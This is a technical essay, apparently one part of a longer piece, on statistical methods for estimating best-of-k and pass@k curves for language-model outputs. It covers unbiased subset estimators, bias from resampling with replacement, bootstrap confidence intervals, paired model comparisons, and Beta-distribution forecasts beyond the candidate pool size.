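Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Creation begins with understanding*, plotted such paths for a system that produces synthetic data tables. In their main experiments, a language model writes ten candidate programs per dataset, and the system keeps one whose output best matches the real data's statistics. In the plots, which cover three datasets, the lowest error among the first k programs generally decreases and then stabilises.

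But the lowest error so far can never rise. The best of ten candidates is also equally likely to be in any position, so half of all ten-step paths are flat over the last five steps, whichever generator is used. The levelling-off in those plots is therefore weak evidence that more programs wouldn't help. Averaging over all subsets of the same programs would have given a better curve without generating any more.

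### The exact result without replacement

The program in step 2 can draw *without replacement*, so all k candidates are different, or *with replacement*, so the same candidate can come up more than once. In both cases a short formula gives the value that the average approaches as B grows, so there is no need to simulate.

Take the case without replacement and an exact scorer first. Sort the n errors from smallest to largest, as x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ. Candidate i is the best of a subset if the subset contains it and the other k − 1 members all come from the n − i candidates ranked below it. There are C(n − i, k − 1) such subsets out of C(n, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The average over all subsets is therefore

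ê(k) = Σ xᵢ · C(n − i, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed over i from 1 to n

This is the *subset estimator*. For n = 10 and k = 4, the best seven candidates get weights of 84, 56, 35, 20, 10, 4 and 1 out of 210. The worst three get zero, because every set of four that includes one of them also includes a better candidate. The weighted errors add up to 25.92, and dividing by 210 gives 0.123.

The best candidate always has weight k/n, and each later weight follows from the one before:

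wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ · (n − i − k + 1) / (n − i)

A program that uses this rule never has to compute large binomial coefficients such as C(200, 100), which has 59 digits. Walder and Karkhanis give an equivalent product formula to avoid the same large numbers.

The estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over all the pools the generator might produce equals the true curve, e(k). Each subset of size k, chosen without regard to the errors, is a set of k independent draws from the generator, so the expected value of its smallest error is e(k). The estimator averages C(n, k) such values, and an average of quantities with the same expectation has that expectation too, even when the quantities are related, as they are here because the subsets overlap. The overlap does limit how much information the subsets provide. Ten candidates give 210 subsets of four, but at most two of them can be chosen without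 sharing a candidate.

Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) use this estimator in *ProofOptimizer* for a graded error with a pass/fail condition. Their model rewrites long mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, to find the shortest proof that still passes. They count a failed rewrite as having the length of the original proof, since the user can always keep the original. Valid and invalid candidates can then be sorted on one scale, as the estimator requires. They write the formula for a maximum and get the minimum by reversing the signs.

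### Pass@k as the pass/fail case

If c of the n candidates pass, the errors are c zeros followed by n − c ones. A subset fails only if all its members come from the n − c failures, so the sum reduces to

estimated failure rate = C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

One minus this is the standard pass@k estimator, which Chen and colleagues introduced with n = 200 and k up to 100. They note that drawing only k programs per problem can give a high-variance estimate, because each problem then contributes a single yes or no.

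The large binomials cancel here too. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for hardware-design code, includes a short function that multiplies one factor for each passing candidate:

C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) = Π (1 − k/j), for j from n − c + 1 to n

Three of the ten rewrites are within the tolerance of 0.20. For k = 4, the estimated failure rate is (1 − 4/8)(1 − 4/9)(1 − 4/10) = 1/6, or 16.7%. For k = 8, the estimate is zero because the pool has only seven failures, so every set of eight contains a pass. Zero is a poor guess at the true rate, since a generator that passes 30% of the time fails eight times in a row about 6% of the time. The estimator is still unbiased, because estimates that are too high from other pools of ten balance those that are too low. *Beyond Pass@k* therefore lists a reasonably large pool relative to k as one of the formula's requirements.

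### What duplicates do to the estimate

A bootstrap in the strict sense draws with replacement. All k draws then have rank i or worse with probability ((n − i + 1)/n)^k, and subtracting the probability that they all have rank i + 1 or worse leaves the probability that the best draw is candidate i. The limit of the resampling average is

ẽ(k) = Σ xᵢ · [((n − i + 1)/n)^k − ((n − i)/n)^k]

You can also derive this formula by taking the exact expression for the curve, the integral of (1 − F(x))^k, and replacing the unknown F(x) with the share of the pool that has an error of x or less. Statisticians call this a *plug-in* estimator. It treats the ten rewrites in the pool as the only ones the generator can produce. For a pass/fail constraint, it replaces p in (1 − p)^k with the observed pass rate c/n.

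| k | Without replacement | With replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.201 | 0.213 |
| 4 | 0.123 | 0.141 |
| 8 | 0.065 | 0.094 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.082 |

The estimates with replacement are higher because drawing the same candidate twice is a wasted draw. Four draws from ten candidates are all different only 50.4% of the time. They contain three different candidates 43.2% of the time, two 6.3% of the time and one 0.1% of the time. Whatever the number of different candidates, every set of that size is equally likely, so the estimate with replacement is a weighted average of subset estimates for smaller k:

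ẽ(4) = 0.504 · ê(4) + 0.432 · ê(3) + 0.063 · ê(2) + 0.001 · ê(1) = 0.141

The same identity holds for any k and n. With an exact scorer, the expected error never rises as k grows, so this mixture is too high on average whenever k is at least 2 and the errors vary. In effect, the program reports the error for a smaller k. Eight draws from ten candidates contain only 5.7 different candidates on average, and a hundred draws from two hundred contain about 79.

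The bias depends mostly on how large k is relative to n. If p is 0.3, the true failure rate of best-of-4 is 24.0%. Sampling with replacement gives an average estimate of 30.1% for pools of ten, but 24.3% for pools of two hundred. The expected number of coinciding pairs among k draws is k(k − 1)/(2n), and the two methods agree closely only when this number is well below one.

### Sorting by score when the scorer is imperfect

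With an imperfect scorer, the program sorts the candidates by score, best first, but the xᵢ in the formula are still their true errors. The weights stay the same because they depend only on rank. The proof of unbiasedness still holds because each subset is a fair trial of the whole procedure, including the scorer's mistakes.

Suppose the scorer wrongly ranks the rewrite with error 0.52 first and puts the other nine in the right order. The true errors, in order of score, are then

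0.52, 0.05, 0.12, 0.18, 0.22, 0.27, 0.31, 0.36, 0.44, 0.70

The estimated curve without replacement is 0.317, 0.250, 0.276 and 0.428 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. A second draw helps because it usually lets the program avoid the worst rewrites, and the misranked rewrite is in only a fifth of pairs. At k = 8, it is in 80% of the subsets and is selected whenever it is present. If the program had recorded the scores in step 4, the curve would have appeared to keep improving through k = 8.

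Duplicates no longer bias the estimate in a fixed direction. Drawing with replacement gives 0.334 at k = 8, below 0.428, because the method still behaves like a smaller k, and here a smaller k does better. Resampling with replacement to check for this kind of decline will therefore tend to underestimate it.

Scorers that only accept or reject produce many ties. If the program breaks ties at random, each tied candidate should get the average of the weights for the group's ranks. When a checker accepts six of ten candidates, each of the six gets the average of the first six weights. Keeping the sorting routine's order for ties is risky, because a routine that sorts by error first and by score second will put the accepted candidate with the lowest error on top.

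*WebGPT* applied the formula to answers from OpenAI's web-searching model. One reward model chose the answers, and a second, trained on separate human comparisons, served as a proxy for true quality. An average of the second model's scores, weighted by rank under the first, predicted human preferences well up to k = 64. *WebGPT* warns that this estimate would probably be too high at much larger k, because the two models share some errors and selection would eventually favor answers that both overrate. Resampling reduces the noise from random draws, but it can't correct errors in the measurements. OpenAI later used the same estimator to plot true quality against the amount of selection.

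The weights can also reduce the number of labels needed, which helps when people have to judge the true error and labelling 200 candidates for each prompt is expensive. At k = 64, the 20 highest-scoring candidates carry more than 99.9% of the weight, so an evaluator interested only in that k can skip the other 180. Small values of k need labels from across the whole pool. At k = 1, all the weights are equal, so a random sample of the pool is enough.

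### The dispute over the biased estimator

Researchers argued about these two estimators in work on hyperparameter tuning before they were common in work on best-of-k sampling. In hyperparameter tuning, someone trains a model many times with different settings, such as the learning rate, and reports the best result. That result tends to improve with more runs, so a laboratory with more computers can make its method look better.

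In *Show Your Work* (2019), Jesse Dodge and colleagues recommended plotting the expected best result against the budget. They also used such curves to work backwards from a published result and estimate how much tuning had produced it. In one case, they estimated about 18 days of GPU time, which the original publication hadn't reported. The mathematics is the same as for best-of-k sampling, with training runs as candidates, accuracy as the score, and a maximum in place of a minimum. They used the plug-in estimator, which is equivalent to drawing with replacement.

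Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the plug-in estimator is biased towards worse results and proposed the subset estimator instead. To show that the bias matters, they smoothed real tuning results for text classifiers into distributions they could sample at will, which gave them the true curves. In one comparison, a simple network did better with few runs, and an LSTM, a more complex network, did better with more. With pools of 25 runs, the plug-in estimates for budgets of 20 to 25 still put the simple network ahead on average, although the LSTM was truly better at those budgets. They also objected to bootstrap confidence intervals for the expected best result.

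Another of their tests is less convincing. They counted how often the plug-in estimate was worse than the truth and compared that share with the 50% they expected from an unbiased estimator. But an unbiased estimator is right on average, and it needn't be too high as often as it is too low. For example, if a pool has ten errors drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the subset estimate at k = 10 is the smallest error, which is below its expected value 61% of the time.

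Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, who made the original proposal, replied a year later in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted that their plug-in estimator was biased but argued that bias is only part of the error. An estimator's *mean squared error* is its squared bias plus its variance. They simulated 10,000 pools of 30 accuracies from a roughly normal distribution with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.07. The subset estimator had the highest variance. A third estimator, which gives every unordered selection with repeats the same weight, had the lowest variance but the largest bias. The plug-in estimator was between the two in both bias and variance, and had the lowest mean squared error.

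Dodge and colleagues then tested how often each estimator leads to choosing the wrong model. They trained two sentiment classifiers 100 times each, and one had the higher expected best result at every budget. They repeatedly drew pools of 15 to 30 of these runs and compared the two models' estimates. The worse model ranked higher more often under the subset estimator than under either biased estimator, so they recommended the biased plug-in estimator.

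This test put the subset estimator at a disadvantage because every comparison was at k = n. There, the pool has only one subset of size k, so the estimate is the pool's single best run. The plug-in estimate spreads its weight over several of the top runs, so it varies less.

Treating the plug-in estimate as a mixture of smaller values of k reconciles the two sides' results. When one model is ahead at every k, as in Dodge and colleagues' test, a smaller k gives the same ranking with less noise. But a smaller k can reverse the ranking if the curves cross, as happened with Tang and colleagues' LSTM.

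Curves also cross in best-of-k sampling. Gu and colleagues tested two versions of their proof-shortening model on a set of hard problems. The version that reinforcement learning had improved on single attempts produced shorter proofs at k = 1, averaging 1,303 tokens against the other version's 1,328. At k = 32, it averaged 1,258 tokens and the other version averaged 1,161. It gained less from repeated draws because its candidates were less varied.

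### Which estimator suits violation error

Dodge and colleagues' recommendation doesn't automatically apply here, for two reasons. The first is variance. When values are normally distributed, the best one in a pool is an outlier that changes a lot from one pool to the next, so giving some weight to the second and third best makes the estimate less variable. Violation error can't go below zero, and if many candidates come close to zero, the smallest errors in the pool vary less than the next smallest, so spreading the weight no longer helps.

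For ten errors drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the true value at k = 10 is 0.091. The subset estimate has a standard deviation of 0.083. The estimate with replacement has a standard deviation of 0.084 and is too high by 0.045 on average. Pass/fail estimates can be worse. With p = 0.3, n = 10 and k = 8, the true failure rate is 5.8%. Subset estimates also average 5.8%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while estimates with replacement average 13.9%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. In both examples, the estimate with replacement has more bias and a larger standard deviation. It could regain its advantage when errors are close to normal, as they can be for a generator that misses by a wide margin.

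The second reason is that a tuning experiment yields one pool per model, whereas a best-of-k evaluation usually covers many prompts. Averaging over prompts shrinks the variance but not the bias. For 100 prompts with p = 0.3 and ten candidates each, the average at k = 4 has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points with either estimator. The subset estimates centre on the true failure rate of 24.0%, while the other estimator's centre on 30.1%.

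For an average over many prompts, the subset estimator is therefore the better default, ideally with a pool several times larger than the largest k being estimated. A pool that large is easier to build for text than for training runs, since a hundred extra candidates usually cost far less than a hundred extra runs. A large pool also makes the choice of estimator less important. Dodge and colleagues found that the three estimators gave very similar curves when the pool held all 100 runs per model. When a pool has to be small, two generators are easier to compare at a k well below n, where the estimate uses many subsets, than at k = n, where one lucky candidate per prompt decides the result.

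## How uncertain the estimated curve is

Even a curve averaged over every subset of a pool would have been different with other prompts or other candidates. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation from prompts data noise and the variation from candidates prediction noise, and their variances add up to the total. Drawing B subsets at random instead of using the exact formula also adds simulation noise, which is the only kind that a larger B reduces.

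For the earlier mix of easy prompts (p = 0.5) and hard ones (p = 0.02), each equally likely, the best-of-10 estimate from 100 prompts with 20 candidates each has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of 4.5 percentage points. The standard error would be 4.1 points if only the choice of prompts varied and 1.9 if only the candidates did. Simulating with B = 1,000 would add less than 0.1 points.

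### Resampling the prompts

The usual way to get an interval is to resample whole prompts:

1. Calculate the subset estimate for every prompt at every k, and store the results with one row per prompt.
2. Draw N rows at random with replacement, where N is the number of prompts.
3. Average the drawn rows to get one resampled curve.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. At each k, take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the resampled curves as a 95% interval.

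Each prompt keeps its pool intact, so the subset estimator works as before. The procedure imitates picking a new set of similar prompts, which suits a claim about how the generator will do on untried prompts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes a model, uses 10,000 resamples. Simulation noise is small with that many, since the lower end of the interval will nearly always fall between the 2.2nd and 2.8th percentiles of the distribution that infinitely many resamples would give.

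For a plain average, the standard deviation of the rows divided by √N gives almost the same answer as the bootstrap. This formula captures variation both across problems and across repeated generations, because each problem's estimate contains noise from its own candidates, and that noise widens the spread between problems. The candidates therefore don't need to be resampled as well. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) uses the formula for its pass@k curves, although it describes the error bars as reflecting variation across problems, not across repeated generations. The bootstrap is more useful for quantities without a simple formula. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* bootstraps an interval for a ratio of two differences in success rate, recomputing both differences on every resample.

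If prompts come in related groups, the program should draw whole groups. In Kelly and colleagues' benchmark, for example, treating the close variants within a family as unrelated would probably make the interval too narrow. Intervals from a few dozen prompts or fewer also tend to be too narrow. Resampling can't correct for prompts that don't resemble the ones users will send.

### When the prompts are fixed

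When a claim concerns only the prompts tested, as with a score on a fixed benchmark, the choice of prompts adds no noise. In the example, the standard error then falls from 4.5 points to 1.9.

For a pass/fail constraint, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* derives the exact variance from the overlap between subsets. Two subsets of size k that share r candidates contain 2k − r different ones, so both subsets fail completely with probability (1 − p)^(2k−r). If they share none, their results are independent. Averaging over all pairs of subsets gives the variance of one prompt's estimate:

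Σ [C(k, r) · C(n − k, k − r) / C(n, k)] · [(1 − p)^(2k−r) − (1 − p)^(2k)], summed over r from 1 to k

The first bracket is the probability that two randomly chosen subsets share exactly r candidates. With p = 0.3, n = 10 and k = 4, two subsets share 1.6 candidates on average, and the standard deviation of the estimate is 22 percentage points, compared with 43 for a single batch of four. For a whole benchmark, the variance of the average is the sum of the N prompts' variances divided by N².

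The formula uses the true p, for which people usually substitute the observed pass rate. If no candidate passes or every candidate does, this substitution gives a misleading standard error of zero. Suppose all 20 candidates for a prompt fail. The estimated failure rate of best-of-10 is then 100%, with a standard error of zero. But a generator with p = 0.139 has a 5% chance of failing 20 times in a row, and its best-of-10 failure rate is only 22%.

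With graded errors, resampling the candidates within each prompt brings back the bias from duplicates. If we draw n candidates from the pool with replacement and apply the subset estimator to them, any k positions in the resampled pool hold k draws with replacement from the original. For the ten rewrites at k = 4, the resampled estimates average 0.141 instead of 0.123. If k is much smaller than n, a reasonable fix is to keep only the spread of the resampled values and centre it on the original estimate.

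Resampling both prompts and candidates with replacement has the same bias. It also counts the candidate noise roughly twice, because the differences between prompts already include that noise.

### Why the bootstrap fails for the best candidate

When k is close to n, even the spread is unreliable, because the estimate depends almost entirely on one or two candidates. At k = 8, the best two of the ten rewrites have 98% of the weight. At k = 10, the estimate is the smallest error, 0.05.

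A resample of ten contains the best rewrite 65% of the time (63% for large pools), and its smallest error is then 0.05. The smallest error is 0.12 in another 24% of resamples and 0.18 in 8%. The 95% interval runs from 0.05 to 0.22 and can't extend lower, because no resample can contain an error below 0.05. If the errors are uniform between 0 and 1, the true expected smallest error at k = 10 falls below such an interval 39% of the time, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 60% of the time.

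Tang and colleagues found the same problem in their tuning data. They simulated 1,000 pools of 50 training runs and calculated a 95% bootstrap interval from each. By k = 20, well below the pool size, only about 70% of the intervals contained the true expected best result. Their explanation is that draws from a pool can never beat its best run, while the chance that at least one of k new runs beats it approaches 1 as k grows. They tested the plug-in estimator, but the subset estimator has the same problem. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, found that the coverage of its intervals also starts close to 95% and then falls as k grows.

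This failure comes from resampling candidates within a pool. Resampling prompts instead estimates the uncertainty of an average over many pools, which the bootstrap does well if there are enough prompts. Each prompt's estimate at k = n is still noisy, but the interval widens to reflect that noise.

Peter Bickel and David Freedman analysed the problem with extremes in 1981. The classical remedy is the *m-out-of-n bootstrap*, which draws resamples of m candidates from a pool of n, with m much smaller than n. With n = 100 and m = 10, about 10% of resamples contain the pool's best candidate, so that candidate no longer dominates the results. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the scores, their version converges to the right distribution of winners as m grows without limit and m/n shrinks to zero.

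To get an interval from this method, the spread has to be rescaled, because the smallest error varies more in a pool of m = 10 than in a pool of n = 100. If F(x) is close to c·x^a near zero, the spread is multiplied by (m/n)^(1/a), which divides it by ten when a = 1 and by about three when a = 2. The user has to estimate a from the few smallest errors, so the correction is least certain for small pools.

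### Intervals for the whole curve

For one prompt with a pass/fail constraint, a standard binomial interval for the pass probability p converts directly into an interval for the best-of-k failure rate, (1 − p)^k, so no bootstrap is necessary. If three of ten candidates pass, the 95% interval for p is 7% to 65%, which gives an interval of 1.5% to 76% for the best-of-4 failure rate. With 60 passes out of 200, the interval for the failure rate narrows to 16% to 34%.

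Every point on this curve depends on the same p, so the interval gives a *simultaneous* band, which contains the entire true curve with the stated probability. The percentile method gives *pointwise* intervals. Each has a 95% chance of containing the true value at its own k, but the chance that all of them do is lower.

Lourie and colleagues construct simultaneous bands for graded results, again in hyperparameter tuning. They first find limits on the distribution function F of the results. If F is continuous, its value at the i-th smallest result in a pool follows a known Beta distribution that doesn't depend on F. They choose a range for each of these values so that all the ranges hold at once with the desired probability. Because F never decreases, these ranges also limit its values between the observed results. The limits on F then give limits on the distribution of the best of k, and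 therefore on the curve. In simulations, the bands contained the true curve at exactly the intended rate.

The bands work better for the median result than for the mean. At 80% confidence, the pool must hold about 6.25 times as many results as the largest k, which means 100 candidates for a single prompt for best-of-16. If k is larger than the pool allows, one side of the band gives no information. For violation error, that would be the lower side, which drops to zero.

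Lourie and colleagues also show that a curve without a band can mislead. In one sample of 25 tuning runs per model from Tang and colleagues' data, the LSTM overtook the simpler network after 13 or 20 runs, depending on the estimator. In another sample of the same size, the LSTM never overtook it. The choice of estimator mattered much less than which runs were in the sample.

All points on the estimated curve come from the same prompts and candidates, so their errors tend to go in the same direction, and the curve can look smooth even when it is imprecise. For a prompt with p = 0.3 and ten candidates, the estimated failure rates at k = 2 and k = 4 have a correlation of 0.95.

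This correlation makes the difference between two points more certain than either point alone. The true failure rate falls by 25 percentage points between k = 2 and k = 4. The estimate of that fall has a standard deviation of 7 points, whereas treating the two estimates as independent would give 30. To judge whether a larger k helps, the program should calculate the difference on each resample and take percentiles of those differences. Comparing two separate intervals would miss many real improvements.

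### How many candidates and how many prompts

A common rule is to generate two to four times as many candidates as the largest k. *QuestA* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, uses at least 2k candidates to reduce the variance of pass@k. Fang, Liu and colleagues (*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck*, 2026) recommend 2k to 4k after calculating the largest error that candidate noise could cause, assuming that every problem has the value of p at which the estimate is noisiest. The table shows their error margins for 2k and 4k, with two more rows from the same calculation.

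| Pool size | Largest standard deviation for one prompt | 95% margin, 164 prompts | 95% margin, 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = k | 50 points | ±7.7 points | ±4.4 points |
| n = 2k | 33 points | ±5.0 points | ±2.9 points |
| n = 4k | 22 points | ±3.4 points | ±1.9 points |
| n = 8k | 15 points | ±2.4 points | ±1.4 points |

Real margins are smaller, since many prompts are either easy or nearly impossible and their estimates vary little. But the table omits the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. On a competition with 30 problems, Fang and colleagues get a worst-case margin of ±7.9 points at n = 4k. If a model always solves half of such problems and never solves the others, the choice of problems adds a margin of ±18 points to any claim about new problems. The 2k-to-4k rule is sensible for a fixed benchmark, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having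 few prompts.

For claims about new prompts, it's often better to spread a fixed number of candidates over more prompts than to draw larger pools for fewer prompts. In the example with easy and hard prompts, 4,000 candidates give a standard error at k = 10 of 4.3 points with 100 prompts and 40 candidates each, 3.2 with 200 prompts and 20 each, and 2.5 with 400 prompts and 10 each. If all prompts are equally hard, larger pools give a smaller standard error. With p = 0.3, k = 4 and 1,600 candidates, it is 1.7 points for 100 pools of 16 and 2.1 for 400 pools of four. Good new prompts may also be expensive to write, while extra candidates are usually not expensive to generate.

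Bay and Yearick describe the limited value of repeated attempts with the *design effect*, a correction from survey sampling. Two people from one household tell a pollster less than two people from different households, and two attempts at one prompt similarly tell less about the average success rate than attempts at two prompts. For that purpose, n attempts at each prompt are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

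attempts at separate prompts. Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two attempts at the same randomly chosen prompt. It equals the variance of p across prompts divided by p̄(1 − p̄), where p̄ is the average p. In the example with easy and hard prompts, ρ is 0.30, so 20 attempts are worth 3.0 and no number of attempts can be worth more than 3.3.

Ignoring which attempts belong to the same task makes results look far too precise. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* simulates 20 tasks with 20 attempts each, and success probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Treating all 400 results as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the mean success rate, compared with 7.3 when grouping attempts by task. More attempts per task would shrink the first figure towards zero, but not the second, because there would still be only 20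 tasks.

The design effect applies to the mean success rate and not to coverage, as Bay and Yearick point out. Best-of-k keeps improving after three draws, despite the figure of 3.3. In the same example, the failure rate with an exact scorer falls from 53% at k = 3 to 33% at k = 20. The attempts at any one prompt are independent, and ρ is positive only because prompts differ in difficulty.

### Comparing two generators

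Prompts that are hard for one generator tend to be hard for another. If the sampled prompts happen to be hard, both curves rise, but the difference between them changes much less. A comparison should therefore use *paired* resampling. In each resample, the program draws one set of prompts, calculates both curves on it and subtracts one from the other. The percentiles of these differences give the interval.

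Larger candidate pools help more when comparing two generators on the same prompts than when measuring one generator. Suppose a second generator has p = 0.03 on the hard prompts instead of 0.02, and the same p as the first on the easy ones. At k = 10 its failure rate is 4.0 points lower. With 100 prompts and pools of 20 candidates, the estimated difference has a standard error of 6.2 points if each generator gets its own random prompts, and 2.9 if they share them. Increasing the pools to 100 candidates lowers the standard error with shared prompts from 2.9 to 1.3 points, but lowers the standard error of the first generator's own failure rate only from 4.5 to 4.2.

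Wang found a similar pattern in real evaluations of more than 100,000 pairs of models. After pairing, candidate noise was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions, so averaging several answers per question reduced the total noise a lot. On the 164 HumanEval problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level if the analysis ignores pairing and uses one answer per problem. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, or to between 2 and 4 with enough answers per problem.

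In another case, Wang compared two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, using 500 software issues. An unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each issue's results over five successive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

Wang's results are for single-attempt correctness. A clear difference at k = 1 may not persist at larger k, so a user needs an interval for the difference at the k they plan to run. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* compares a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on about 500 business tasks. Training raised the single-attempt success rate by 4 to 15 points in all five business areas, but the 95% intervals for the difference in coverage at k = 5 and k = 20 included zero.

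## Predicting beyond the pool size

A user with 16 candidates per prompt may want to know whether 1,000 would fix most of the remaining failures. The subset estimator works only for k up to n, which is 16 here. Resampling with replacement gives an estimate for any k, but it treats each prompt's observed pass rate as the true one. A prompt with no passes in 16 draws therefore fails at every k, and the estimated failure rate levels off at the share of such prompts, even if every prompt is solvable.

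A prompt with p = 0.001 has a 98.4% chance of producing no passes in 16 draws, so its pool nearly always looks like that of an impossible prompt. With 1,000 draws, it has a 63% chance of producing at least one pass, while the impossible prompt still has none. Schaeffer and colleagues note that n samples lack the resolution to measure success rates between zero and 1/n. A different resampling scheme wouldn't help, for pass/fail or graded error, because every scheme only reuses candidates already in the pool.

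### Fitting a distribution of success rates

One prompt's pool contains little information about a small p, but the pools of many prompts together show roughly how success rates are distributed. A forecast can use that distribution if we assume a shape for it. The usual choice is the Beta distribution. If p follows a Beta distribution with parameters α and β, a prompt has c passes in n draws with probability

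C(n, c) · B(α + c, β + n − c) / B(α, β)

A program finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. It then puts them into the earlier formula for the average failure rate, B(α, β + k) / B(α, β), which holds for any k.

Suppose each of many prompts gets three draws, and prompts with zero, one, two and three passes are equally common. A Beta distribution with α = β = 1, which spreads p evenly between 0 and 1, fits these counts exactly. The forecast failure rate is then 1/(k + 1), which is about 1% at k = 100.

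Schaeffer and colleagues made forecasts in this way by fitting a distribution to rounded success rates. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, fit the counts directly with the formula above. They also explain why the older method, which fits a straight line to −log(coverage) on logarithmic axes, does badly. Ordinary regression assumes independent, equally noisy points, but these points all come from the same counts and their noise varies with k. Its fitted lines often predicted success rates above 100%.

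Kazdan and colleagues ran their tests on 10,000 recorded attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in coding, maths and jailbreaking. They used a small part of the data to forecast coverage at k between 10 and 1,000, then compared the forecasts with the values from all the attempts. Their method came closest to the true values across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of its competitors'. Schaeffer and colleagues' method consistently underestimated coverage at large k.

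### Giving hard prompts more draws

Part of the improvement comes from how Kazdan and colleagues allocate draws. Their program makes its next attempt at the prompt with the fewest successes so far. If several prompts tie, it picks the one with the fewest attempts, and it breaks any remaining ties at random.

The paper illustrates the benefit with 100 problems, half with a success probability of p = 0.3 per draw and half impossible. With a budget of 2,000 draws, equal allocation would give each problem 20. The adaptive rule stops drawing on a problem after its first success, which takes about 3.3 draws for an easy problem, leaving about 37 draws for each impossible one. The extra failures make it less plausible that those problems are merely hard. The rule helps little when most problems are hard, because few easy problems free up draws.

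Adaptive allocation distorts simple pass rates, because the program stops sampling easy problems right after a success. The likelihood used to fit the Beta distribution doesn't need a correction, because the choice of the next problem depends only on recorded outcomes. This assumes that the success rates follow a Beta distribution.

One simulation used 64 problems, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 256 draws in total. The Beta fit's forecast of coverage at k = 1,000 had a root-mean-square error of 0.4 percentage points with equal allocation and 0.2 with adaptive allocation. Schaeffer and colleagues' method had errors of 17 and 5 points, respectively. The simulation favors the Beta fit because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution. The average failure rate at k = 1,000 is also only about 0.1%, so an error of 0.2 points is twice the failure rate itself.

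Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited draws, the forecast may not approach the true value. The fit approaches the best-fitting Beta distribution, which can differ from the real distribution. For the earlier mix of easy prompts (p = 0.5) and hard ones (p = 0.02), the best-fitting Beta has α ≈ 0.56 and β ≈ 1.76. It predicts a failure rate of 33% at k = 10, where the true rate is 41%, and 9.6% at k = 100, where the true rate is 6.6%. At k = 1,000 it predicts 2.7%, but the true rate is below one in a billion. The prediction is so high because the Beta distribution includes a tail of ever harder prompts, while the hardest prompts in this mix have p = 0.02.

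### Forecasts from five attempts

In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) use a more flexible shape: a weighted mixture of up to four Beta distributions. They choose the number of components using a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters. The forecast is the weighted average of the components' failure rates. A fit takes at most 1.4 seconds on one processor core.

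They tested it on 104 combinations of model and benchmark with 80 attempts per question. The table shows the average error when they used only five of those attempts to forecast coverage at k = 60. The plug-in column comes from putting each question's observed pass rate into the formula.

| Questions | Questions per benchmark | Plug-in error | Beta-mixture error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four maths competitions | 30 | 12.3 points | 4.6 points |
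| Five other maths competitions | 30 to 53 | 8.8 points | 3.8 points |
| Graduate-level exam questions | 3,600 | 17.9 points | 1.6 points |

The criterion selected a single Beta distribution in 95% of fits, including every fit to the exam questions with five attempts. Nearly all of the gain over the plug-in estimate therefore comes from pooling information across questions rather than from the mixture. When k is no larger than the number of attempts, the subset estimator was more accurate than the mixture on every dataset, as Tironi and colleagues point out.

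They also calculate confidence intervals from the fit. For 20 models on a 30-problem competition, all the intervals contained the value from 80 attempts. This is weaker support than it seems, because the intervals allow for a different choice of problems, while the values from 80 attempts came from the same 30 problems. At k = 60, that allowance made the coverage intervals 25 points wide on average.

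A single smooth distribution can also miss a group of prompts that almost never succeed. In *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues find that adding a separate share of prompts at p = 0 is particularly informative when many tasks have success rates near zero. But the size of that share again depends on an assumption about prompts whose pools contain only failures.

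### What n draws per prompt can determine

More prompts make the forecast less noisy, but *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that no number of them makes the assumed shape unnecessary. n draws on each prompt determine only the first n *moments* of the distribution of success rates, meaning the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ.

A prompt with success rate p has c passes in n draws with probability C(n, c)·p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c). This is a polynomial in p of degree n, so its average over prompts depends only on the first n moments of p. Even with infinitely many prompts, the share of prompts with each count would determine only those n moments. The failure rate R(k) is the average of (1 − p)^k, a polynomial of degree k, so these moments are enough to calculate it when k is at most n. When k is larger, R(k) also depends on higher moments, which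 the counts don't determine.

The three-draw example shows what this means in practice. An even spread of p between 0 and 1 makes all four counts equally common, and so do both of these sets of prompts:

- half the prompts have p = 0.211 and half have p = 0.789;
- a sixth of the prompts are impossible, two thirds have p = 0.5, and a sixth always succeed.

In the second set, for example, a prompt has no passes in three draws with probability 1/6 + (2/3)·(1/8) = 1/4. With only three draws per prompt, no number of prompts could distinguish the three cases, but their failure rates differ when k exceeds three.

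| k | Two success rates | Even spread | One sixth impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4 | 19.4% | 20.0% | 20.8% |
| 10 | 4.7% | 9.1% | 16.7% |
| 100 | almost 0 | 1.0% | 16.7% |

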